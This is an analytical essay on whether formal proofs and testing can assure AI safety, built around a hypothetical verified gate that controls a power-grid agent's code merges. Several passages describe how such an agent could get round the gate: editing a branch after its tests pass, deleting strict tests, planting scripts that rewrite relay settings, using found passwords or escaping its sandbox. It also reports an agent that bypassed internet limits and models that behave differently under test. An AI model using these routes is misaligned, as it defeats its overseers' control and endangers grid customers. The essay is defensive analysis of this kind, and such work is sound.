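A proof about the compiled program doesn't have to assume that the compiler is correct. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason for proving properties of machine code, along with the fact that the same method then works for programs in any language. The original seL4 proof covered C code and assumed that the compiler was correct, though later work extended the proof to the compiled kernel.

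Libnanews' *Signal* reports that its proof has a trusted base of about 26,000 lines, which specify the security properties and describe the machine. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but about three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

Human experts reviewed every specification, and the researchers also tested whether the specifications were strong enough. If the formal definition of secrecy were so weak that any program satisfied it, the agents could prove a broken version of Signal secure as easily as the real one. The researchers therefore reintroduced two real bugs, which Signal's developers had already fixed, into an isolated copy of the code. Both times, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the system produced a machine-checked proof that the buggy version was insecure. This is better evidence than a failure to prove the buggy version secure, which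 might only mean that the agents stopped too early.

The test shows that the specification rules out these two bugs. It is weak evidence about other bugs, because a specification that caught only half of all such bugs would still catch both one time in four. More planted bugs, chosen by people who did not help write the specification, would make the test much more informative.

The proof also doesn't establish that Signal as a whole is secure. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that it covers a small test program built around Signal's library, for sessions and messages between two people, and not the whole library. The proof takes the basic cryptographic operations as assumptions. Tom's Hardware notes that it probably wouldn't catch code added to the app to copy messages elsewhere.

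The speed is still remarkable. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, the researchers had help from the Signal Foundation's earlier verification of parts of the code, and Google did not disclose what the project cost. The comparison with seL4's twenty person-years is therefore rough. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents moved CompCert into Lean in six weeks, but those agents started from a finished proof.

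### Errors in the specification

Tom's Hardware quotes DeepMind's researchers as writing in the Signal paper that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The researchers spent most of their effort on specifications.

In an experiment by Anthropic, a model found many more software bugs when it was given the rule the code was supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the company asked its Claude Mythos 5 model to find 21 old logic bugs, in which software breaks such a rule. When the model attempted an informal proof that the code was correct, it found all 21 bugs with the rule supplied, but only 8 when it had to work out the rule from the code. Ordinary code review by the same model did better without the rule, finding 11 bugs, and found 20 with it. Some newer models could recall many of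 the older bugs from training, so the counts may overstate their ability, but this hardly explains why supplying the rule made such a difference.

An AI system can also write the specification that the code is checked against. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, discuss an example involving the software around a model. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code product at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into a formal description. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. A model that infers the specification from the code may copy a mistake from the code into the specification, and the proof will then succeed despite the mistake.

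The gate for the grid agent could easily have such a mistake. Engineers usually submit a change as a branch, a named copy of the code that they can keep editing. Suppose the specification lets the gate merge a branch only if its tests have passed. The agent submits a harmless branch, waits for the tests to pass, and then adds a new edit before the merge. The gate then merges untested code into the software that runs the grid, without violating the specification. To prevent this, the specification has to refer to the exact contents of the code, typically through a cryptographic fingerprint. The proof then assumes that nobody can produce two different changes with the same fingerprint, much as the Signal proof assumes that the basic cryptographic operations are sound.

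### The machine underneath

Even when the specification is correct, a proof depends on everything that runs the program. A researcher fuzzed a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* traces the bug to Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The theorem about zlib was true, but it didn't cover the runtime.

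Proofs about instructions also don't cover a processor that departs from its published description because of a design fault, heat or a stray particle. The operator can reduce this risk by using error-correcting memory or running the gate on two different machines, and can estimate the remaining risk from failure records.

A processor can also follow its description and still leak secrets through a side channel, such as the time it takes to do a calculation. Suppose the test server signs each "passed" message with a secret key, and signing takes slightly longer for some keys than for others. An agent that can time enough signatures might work out the key and forge a message. The usual defence is to write code whose running time doesn't depend on the secret, but a proof that the code computes the right signature doesn't show that it has this property. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which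 uses proofs to check security software that AI agents write, therefore adds timing tests. It also compares the software with independent implementations, since proofs prevent only the kinds of defect they cover.

### What the operator has installed

The verified code may not be the code that runs. The proofs about curve25519-dalek cover its portable version but not the faster versions for processors that can handle several numbers at once. An operator who changes one build setting could therefore switch to unverified code without noticing.

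Labels such as "verified" make this harder to see. In February 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software reported finding five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) gives one side of a bitter dispute, and Cryspen replied with its own essay. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it was working with another firm to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, later had to explain that the proofs established strong properties for certain parts of the system.

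The operator also needs to know which model is sending the requests, because the tests behind the behaviour claim apply only to the model that was tested. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a trial with Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. A computer needs about 20 seconds to check the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, but producing replies this way costs about 72 times as much per GPU as normal service. This could be affordable for a few important merges a day. The team has proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but it doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them. A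 valid proof shows only which model replied, not whether the reply was sensible.

### The grid operator's limits claim

Under the limits claim, the agent can merge into only one repository, can merge only tested changes, and can't modify the relay settings. Kohli and Chaudhuri mention power-grid software as a possible use for their method. A gate of a few hundred lines would be far smaller than Signal's library, and proving that the gate follows these rules now looks feasible at modest cost.

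The first part also depends on the rest of the operator's network. If the agent finds an engineer's password in a log file, or gets out of its sandbox as several AI agents did in 2026, it can reach another repository without going through the gate, even though every theorem about the gate is still true. The operator needs to list every route by which software reaches the grid and regularly try to find routes missing from the list.

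The rule about tests has a weakness if the tests are in the same repository as the code, because the agent could submit a change that deletes a strict test. If the remaining tests passed, the gate would merge the change, and later changes would no longer have to pass the deleted test. The operator can prevent this by moving the tests to a place where only people can edit them.

The relay rule is harder to get right. A gate that only rejects changes to the file containing the settings would let the agent add a harmless-looking script elsewhere that rewrites this file when it runs. To catch every such script, the gate would have to predict what arbitrary code does, which Rice's theorem rules out. It is much easier to have the relays refuse all commands from the grid's control software and accept new settings only from a separate system that engineers operate. The proof then has to cover only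 this restriction, regardless of what the agent's code contains.

To put the remaining doubt into numbers, let s be the chance that the specification is wrong in a way that matters within the year, b the chance that the rest of the trusted base fails, and r the chance that something gets round the gate. If the proof is valid, then

$$P(\text{not } L) \le s + b + r.$$

The operator had allowed the limits claim a 1 in 30,000 chance of failing. If s, b and r were each below 1 in 100,000, their sum would be below 1 in 33,000, just within that allowance. The record of verified software so far does not support such a small value for s. Planted faults, outside reviewers and years of use can lower the estimate, but they provide observations rather than proof.

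Suppose the operator manages all this and the limits claim is true. During a heatwave, the agent submits a new rule for cutting off customers in an emergency. The rule passes every test, but no test covers two large power stations failing within the same minute. The gate merges the rule, as the theorem requires. When two stations do fail this way, the rule cuts off too few customers too late, and the grid goes down.

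## Surveys, programme records and costs: can the provable route compete?

The verified gate could not prevent that blackout, because the operator relied on the agent's judgement for the emergency rule. A proof would have helped only if it had covered the rule itself. Developers could try to build AI systems that prove something about everything they propose, but customers may prefer ordinary agents if these are cheaper, more capable or available sooner, and the safer systems would then prevent few accidents because hardly anyone would use them.

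### Capability, running cost, delay and range

A provable system can be worse at its job than a conventional one. For example, image classifiers trained to be easier to verify make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and they lose more accuracy as the guarantees get stronger.

The provable route can also cost more to run, though this matters less if the customer needs few proofs. If one reply in 1,000 needed a FlashProve proof of which model wrote it, at about 72 times the normal cost, the grid agent's total running cost would rise by about 7% (0.999 + 0.001 × 72 = 1.071).

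Delay can be a much greater handicap, because rivals keep improving in the meantime. Suppose the length of the tasks that the best AI systems can complete doubles every four months. If a developer is m months late, its rivals' systems can by then complete tasks that are longer by a factor of

$$2^{m/4}.$$

For a delay of six weeks the factor is about 1.3. For a delay of two years it is 64.

The remaining measure is the range of tasks the proofs cover. Engineers can prove that a library won't crash or that a power line stays within its limits, but nobody can state precisely what makes advice to an engineer sensible. A customer who wants one assistant for all its work may reject a system that can do only a tenth of it, even at a lower price.

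### What experts expect

In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a qualitative survey, people who verify software in industry and academia report obstacles that affect both cost and delay. These include the expertise required, the upkeep of proofs, too little control over automated tools, and poor usability.

The work of maintaining a proof is easy to underestimate. If engineers change a program every day and need three days to repair its proof each time, the proof never catches up with the program. AI provers could shorten the repair, but someone would still have to decide whether each change alters what the program should do. Researchers can use a qualitative survey to identify such problems, but not to measure how common they are.

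O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked the broader question of which technical research would do most to make AI reliable and secure. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in each area, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey listed 105 research areas, and respondents rated only those they knew.

For each area, respondents said on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements. One was that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The other was that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

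| Research area | Importance (number of raters) | Tractability (number of raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
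| Tests of ability in cyberattacks | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

None of these areas concerned proofs. Six of the top ten were about better evaluations of dangerous abilities, and respondents generally favoured practical testing and monitoring over theory. They considered eight other areas highly important but too hard to tackle with $10 million over two years. These involved either security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain, or a deep understanding of how models work.

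The ranking is fragile because so few people rated each area. All three people who rated the importance of the top area gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 2, its average importance would have been 4 and its score 17, below all the others in the table. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as only directional.

The question's wording also disadvantages expensive, long-term research. A respondent could believe that verification deserves $100 million over ten years and still rate its tractability low. Respondents rated their own specialities, so it is not very surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

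*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) discusses proofs and concludes that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though further work may help. It lists AI-written code and the software that supports or contains a model among the things formal methods could verify. The experiments on neural networks and on the software around them support this distinction between model behaviour and code.

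Surveys like these can show what specialists struggle with and what they would fund next. They are much weaker evidence about whether provable systems could compete. Few people have built both kinds of system at scale. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents also all answered more than a year before AI agents wrote the proofs about Signal and the 123 open-source libraries, so their ratings can't reflect how much those results lowered the price of a proof.

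### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British funding agency ARIA has tested the provable route in practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and closely followed the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. Under the original plan, some researchers would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, others would train AI systems to use the tools, and further teams would apply the results in industry.

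ARIA's programme centred on a "gatekeeper". On a power grid, for example, an AI system might propose a plan for balancing supply and demand, with a proof that the plan was safe according to a model of the grid. The gatekeeper would check the proof before letting the plan reach the controls. ARIA hoped useful demonstrations would persuade people that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

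In November 2025 the programme cancelled the £18 million machine-learning phase, about 30% of its budget, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills "by default", so a team paid to develop those skills would add little. He had already concluded that he would probably select no team when a colleague suggested stopping the selection immediately.

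Nora Ammann later took over as programme director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, she explains that the £18 million went to the tools instead. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity, and runs until the end of 2027.

Her main argument is that AI now produces software much faster than anyone can verify it. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At the rate of the seL4 project, verifying 16,000 lines would take about 37 person-years, more than a hundred times as long as writing them by hand. (The comparison is rough, since the seL4 figure includes new tools and a microkernel is unusually difficult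 to verify.)

This record can be read as a defeat for the provable route. The programme set out to show how powerful AI in general should be deployed, but now concentrates on securing software and infrastructure. It gave up training its own AI systems because the default path was moving faster, and there was no agreement to make gatekeepers compulsory.

Dalrymple interprets the cancellation more hopefully. In his view, general models supply what the programme was going to pay for. A programme director has an obvious reason to present a cancellation this way, but the proofs that general-purpose AI systems wrote in 2026, within a year of the interview, support his view. They were long, machine-checked proofs about real software.

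Both readings are partly right, because the gatekeeper needed more than a prover. General models have largely supplied the prover, but not a trustworthy model of the grid or a way to decide which risks are acceptable, and they can't make governments agree. The provable route also now depends on the companies it was supposed to compete with. If those companies stopped offering their best models, or the models became unreliable, verification would slow down. Ammann's plan doesn't require blind trust in AI agents, but how much they can contribute still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, which she lists among her open questions.

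The programme may even speed up the default path. ARIA plans to release its tools freely, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train new models on them, because a proof checker gives a reward that is hard to get by cheating. He calls this a "win-win", since better models would make the tools more useful. But training a model to write proofs may also improve its other reasoning, which would give developers more capable models without any proof of how they behave.

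Ammann proposes sensible standards for judging the programme's success. Verified software should survive changes, attacks and integration with other systems, and real users should be able to compare it with what they already have. Meeting these standards would be better evidence of competitiveness than another proof about code that never changes.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, is taking a different route with the Scientist AI, the proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. General models won't necessarily supply what this system needs. They can learn to write proofs because companies already want them to be good at mathematics and programming, but companies have less reason to train them to give consistent probabilities that don't depend on the models' goals. LawZero therefore has to develop this training itself,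 while companies with far more money improve their agents.

A Scientist AI that replaced the grid agent would, by design, do fewer kinds of tasks. It could estimate how likely a rule is to cause a blackout, but it wouldn't write and merge the rule. Customers who pay for agents so they can hand over whole tasks would find it less useful.

The provable route could compete more easily as a guardrail, because the operator could then keep its conventional agent. The added cost would depend on how much computation the guardrail needs. If checking an action took a tenth as much computation as producing it, total computation would rise by 10%. If the guardrail had to be as large as the agent and consider ten interpretations of the safety policy separately, checking could take more computation than the agent's own work. Sharing computation between interpretations might reduce this, but *Safety from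 Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is a theoretical argument about what to measure, so the operator can't learn from it how accurate or expensive a working guardrail would be.

The guardrail's developer might also save time by starting from an existing language model and training it to predict well. But the developer would then need evidence that the training had removed any tendency to deceive, which would again mean evaluating a finished model.

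### Greenblatt's argument about short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI is developed within a few years. A high-assurance case would show convincingly that the chance of a catastrophe is very low. His argument applies to any kind of safety case, but it is especially serious for proofs because they require so much preparation.

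A company would have to be able to write such a case and be willing to wait until it could. Its willingness depends heavily on how far ahead it is. A company with a three-month lead can wait six weeks and stay ahead, but if its safety case needs two years, it will fall 21 months behind unless its rivals wait too. Its managers may also believe that the most careful company should stay in front, and conclude that waiting would make the world less safe.

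Greenblatt also worries that writing these cases distorts reasoning. If a company can't deploy its model without a finished case, the people writing it know which conclusion their employer needs. They may look harder for evidence that supports that conclusion and describe serious doubts as minor assumptions. The Nimrod case shows how this can happen, since its writers began from the belief that the aircraft was safe. A company might reason more honestly if it admitted that the risk was high and then asked how to reduce it.

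Supporters of safety cases can reply that the same pressure affects any test a company must pass before it can sell its product. Outsiders can at least challenge a written argument. Pressure from the company also can't change a proof checker's result, though an engineer under pressure can still choose a weaker theorem or a convenient world model.

Another possible reply is that a company can write a partial case and state openly what the case doesn't show. This seems right, and it avoids much of the distortion as long as permission to deploy doesn't depend on a favourable conclusion. But a partial case is not a high-assurance one, so anyone who gives this reply accepts Greenblatt's main point.

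His argument is much weaker against proofs about components. DeepMind's agents needed four weeks for Signal's core protections, and a gate of a few hundred lines would probably take less. A company could do this while training its next model. Nobody knows what would have to be proved about the behaviour of the model itself, so even a company willing to wait for a proof would not know how long it would take.

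### The default path is becoming more expensive

The default path costs more than it did in 2024, which makes it easier for the provable route to compete. As models have become more dangerous, their developers have had to spend more on monitoring them, securing them and sometimes stopping work.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute being monitored (the computing power that runs trained models). A company that monitored half of its use this way would need 10% more inference compute overall, a substantial expense if it spends billions on computing.

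OpenAI has also lost time. In August 2026 it announced that it had taken a two-week pause from deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, it paused further training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release.

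On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

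WPXI also reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. However, the delay doesn't stop all progress. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing.

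Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and restricted the internal use of another during testing. It will try waiting 14 days before using a more capable new model to help develop the next one. A company that trained four such models a year would wait a total of 56 days. Amodei proposes that the law initially require 60 to 90 days. Four waits of 90 days would take up 360 days of the year, so the company could hardly use each model for development before the next one arrived.

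Some of these costs would remain even if the models were provable. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the extra time is meant both to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic has moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and is moving more than 100 others. A developer of provable systems would still have to protect valuable weights, so only part of this effort makes up for the lack of a proof.

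The delay is still evidence against the strongest version of Greenblatt's argument, because a leading company chose to lose time for safety when no immediate incident forced it to. Investors did not obviously punish the company. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading, though one day's price can reflect other things. But six weeks is far less time than a proof of the model's behaviour would need, which is probably years, if such a proof is possible at all.

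### Cheaper proofs

Cost is only one reason so little software is verified. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also lists missing tools and users' failure to adopt verified code. To verify a program, researchers need an exact mathematical account of what its programming language means, which old languages may lack. COBOL, which banks and governments still use widely, exists in so many variants that even writing a complete compiler for it is difficult.

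AI can help to build these foundations, as it did when DeepMind's agents described the instructions of an Arm processor. It can also repair proofs after each change, which would address the complaint about upkeep. Making proofs less expensive does less to encourage adoption. For example, a bank may keep its old program because nobody wants to risk replacing it, even if a verified version is free.

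Ammann also wants to extend proofs to new kinds of system. She thinks it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. Instead, an AI system could search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of how far a system is from its resting state.

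Let x be the amount by which the grid's frequency differs from normal, and let f(x) be the difference one second later, with the controller running. The certificate is a function V that is zero when x is zero, positive everywhere else, and always falling:

$$V(f(x)) < V(x)\quad\text{for every } x \neq 0.$$

If f and V are continuous and x can't leave the range the proof covers, this guarantees that the frequency returns towards normal. For example, if the controller shrinks every deviation by at least a fifth each second, V(x) = x² works, because the squared deviation falls to at most 0.64x². A real grid has thousands of interacting quantities, too many for anyone to guess the right function by hand. An AI system can instead train a second neural network to serve as V, and a verifier can then check the inequality.

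This could considerably widen the range of provable systems, but only where engineers can write down f, and no equivalent equation describes how an engineer reacts to bad advice.

Cheaper proofs would also make the default path safer and therefore more attractive. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* describes an AI safety researcher whose plan for containing AI systems depended heavily on SSH, the standard program for logging in to other computers, and who asked for help making sure it wasn't broken. A company could verify its version of SSH and keep training unproved models behind it, so in this part of the market the two routes complement each other more than they compete.

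### Legal requirements

A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, but if a law makes all of them wait, their relative positions hardly change. Regulation could therefore remove much of the disadvantage that Greenblatt describes, at least among companies under the same law.

But the rules Amodei proposes would not require proofs. According to WPXI, he wants risk assessments for commercial models, compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and outside evaluators with much the same access as employees. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not improved to match. Such a law would slow the default path, which would still rely on tests and judgement. Provable systems would gain a clear advantage only if the regulator set a risk limit that could not be verified by testing, or gave faster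 approval to systems with proofs.

Law could also change who pays for an accident. Suppose a blackout costs £500 million, and a proof about the gate lowers the yearly chance of one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. (All these figures are invented.) The proof then prevents an average loss of

$$0.0009 \times £500\text{ million} = £450{,}000$$

a year. If the proof costs £50,000 a year to produce and maintain, it is a bargain for society. But homes and businesses suffer most of the damage in a blackout. If the operator bears only a tenth of the loss, it saves £45,000 a year and has no financial reason to buy the proof. Making the operator liable for more of the damage would change its decision without any rule about verification.

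Legislation may come too late to matter. In a June 2026 essay on regulation, Amodei worried that early government action was at least a year behind AI's progress. National laws also leave foreign competitors free to continue, and Ammann now considers an international agreement that could bind them less likely.

Governments can act faster as customers. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* describes purchasing as the fastest option available in the United States, where federal agencies are among the largest buyers of AI for critical infrastructure, logistics, health care and defence. The article recommends that agencies try buying verified systems in a few programmes. This would create demand, provided the contracts state exactly which property the supplier has to prove.

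### Narrow markets

Some customers will accept less capability or fewer tasks in exchange for stronger assurance. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes buildings that would run trained models while protecting them from the most advanced state attackers. The design uses formal methods for its most critical parts and includes data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. The software would be fixed and outside connections limited, so the centres would mainly suit national security and emergencies, and most businesses would find them too restrictive.

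Infrastructure is a larger market. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall, a program that controls which messages can pass between networks. Many power stations and water systems that once communicated over dedicated wires now use the internet, so an attacker who gets past the firewall may be able to reach physical equipment. A firewall has a much clearer specification than an assistant, and ARIA expects to learn faster from software than from physical machines. Ammann also hopes to apply verification to balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials, where she expects benefits worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

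In such a market, the grid operator could ask for a proof about the emergency rule that failed. It could require the agent to write all rules for cutting off customers in a small language without open-ended loops, so that a verifier could check the rules against a model of the grid. A grid with 200 power stations has 19,900 pairs that could fail together. If one computer took a minute to check a new rule against one pair for a whole range of demand, 100 computers could check it against every pair in about three hours and 20 minutes. The verifier would have rejected the heatwave rule, provided the model of the grid was accurate enough.

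Checking every group of three stations, about 1.3 million cases, would take the same computers nine days. The operator would have to decide whether the check was worth the wait. The agent could now propose only rules that the small language can express. It could still review the rest of the grid's software without these limits, but the operator would again have to rely on tests there.

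## Statistics: how much a clean test record can establish

If the grid agent reviews 5,000 changes and lets no harmful one through, the operator can be 95% confident that it lets a harmful change through in fewer than about 1 in 1,700 reviews. This follows from the rule of three, common in medicine, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. Establishing a failure rate as low as a safety case needs takes far more trials than most developers can run.

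### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.$$

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

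To claim with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is at most one in a million tasks, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs about 4.7 million trials.

The grid operator allowed the behaviour claim a 1 in 30,000 chance of failing within a year. At 10,000 merges a year, that is about 1 in 300 million per merge. Testing to that limit would take 900 million clean trials, or 90,000 years of the agent's ordinary work. Even then, an agent with a failure rate just above the limit would have a 5% chance of passing, which is far more than 1 in 30,000.

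The trials also have to be independent and representative of real work. Replaying the same 5,000 changes 180,000 times produces 900 million runs, but the operator still learns about only 5,000 changes. A model that can distinguish tests from real work may also behave differently when tested.

### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers have faced the same problem. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before it fails. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still wait about 114 years.

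Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Frequent bugs show up first, so each improvement takes longer than the last.

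Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that receives only one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to process it, could meet the same standard after about 16 months of continuous testing, because engineers can run it much faster in tests than it would run in use. They considered this exception of little use because a flight controller receives about ten inputs a second.

The grid agent is closer to the exception, because it merges roughly one change an hour. If each review takes ten minutes, 10,000 copies of the agent could complete 900 million reviews in under two years. A large developer might be able to afford the computing, but somebody would have to supply 900 million different, realistic changes and decide whether the agent had judged each one correctly. Butler and Finelli point out that checking the answers often takes longer than running the program.

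### An even chance of an equally long clean future

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but the operator would rather know the chance of getting through next year without a harmful merge. Calculating that chance requires a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests.

Suppose the operator has no idea and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of k clean trials in a row, averaged over all these values, is

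$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next m trials are clean, given that the first n were, is the chance of n + m clean trials divided by the chance of n:

$$P(\text{next } m \text{ clean}\mid n \text{ clean})=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

If m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. After a year of 10,000 clean merges, the operator has an even chance of another clean year. The chance of nine more clean years is 10%.

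Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, obtained the same result for software that runs continuously. An observer with no prior belief has to see a system run for a billion hours without a failure before giving it an even chance of surviving another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic. The calculation above assumes at the start that an agent is as likely to fail on most tasks as on few. But a more favourable prior helps only if it is very strong. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who watches a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In the more favourable of their two examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

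A good development method is weak evidence too. If a company has used a method on ten projects and all ten met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the eleventh an 11/12, or 92%, chance of meeting its targets. This may be enough for an ordinary product, but not for an aircraft.

One solution is to require less reliability from the software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. The plant then needed separate safety systems to reach the required overall reliability.

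### Combining tests with prior confidence

An expert can rarely justify a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, but may be able to justify part of one. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only that part, and selects the prior that gives the most pessimistic prediction among all those consistent with it.

The simplest version starts from one number, P₀, the probability that a program has no dangerous faults at all. A faultless program never fails, however long it runs. If the program does have faults, it fails at some unknown rate q. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single value of q. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is then

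$$\frac{P_0+(1-P_0)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P_0+(1-P_0)(1-q)^{n}}.$$

The assessor looks for the q that makes this smallest. A high q or a very low q reduces it only slightly, because a program that fails often is unlikely to have passed n trials, and one that very rarely fails would probably pass the next m as well. When m equals n, the minimizing q is a little below 1/n.

With P₀ at 50%, the chance that an equally long future run is also clean is at least 83%, compared with 50% for the operator who had no idea. With P₀ at 90%, it is at least 97%. The table applies the formula to the grid operator's target, a chance below 1 in 30,000 of any failure in the next 10,000 tasks.

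| Belief before the tests | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally likely | 300 million |
| 50% chance of no dangerous faults | 84 million |
| 90% chance | 12 million |
| 99% chance | 1.1 million |
| 99.9% chance | 106,000 |

A proof could supply this kind of confidence. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest estimating P₀ from the number of faults such programs usually contain and the share that verification catches. Suppose, using invented figures, that programs like the gate contain 0.5 dangerous faults on average, and that the proof and the review of its specification together catch 98% of them. The average falls to 0.01, so the chance that any fault remains is at most 1%. The operator then needs about 1.1 million clean trials, which a computer could run in a day at 13 requests a second. Twice as many trials would leave half of the allowance for the limits claim to cover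 the chance that something gets round the gate.

This is a much better position than either the proof or the tests could provide alone. The record of verified software doesn't justify claiming that the chance of a wrong specification is only 1 in 100,000, but 1 in 100 is easier to defend, and the tests can supply the remaining evidence. But the tests have to include requests that would expose a mistake. If the gate lets the agent edit a branch after the branch's tests have passed, a million requests from agents that never try this will not reveal the mistake.

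The 98% is also hard to establish. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, observes that good safety-critical software should show no faults after its developers finish it, so nobody can measure a standard's value by counting the faults it prevents. Nor can the records of past products show that they were fault-free, because a program that has run for 20 years without failing may still contain a fault. To allow for this, Strigini and Povyakalo treat such a program as having a failure rate near zero rather than exactly zero.

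In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. A gate of a few hundred lines now looks like a reasonable candidate for this kind of assurance.

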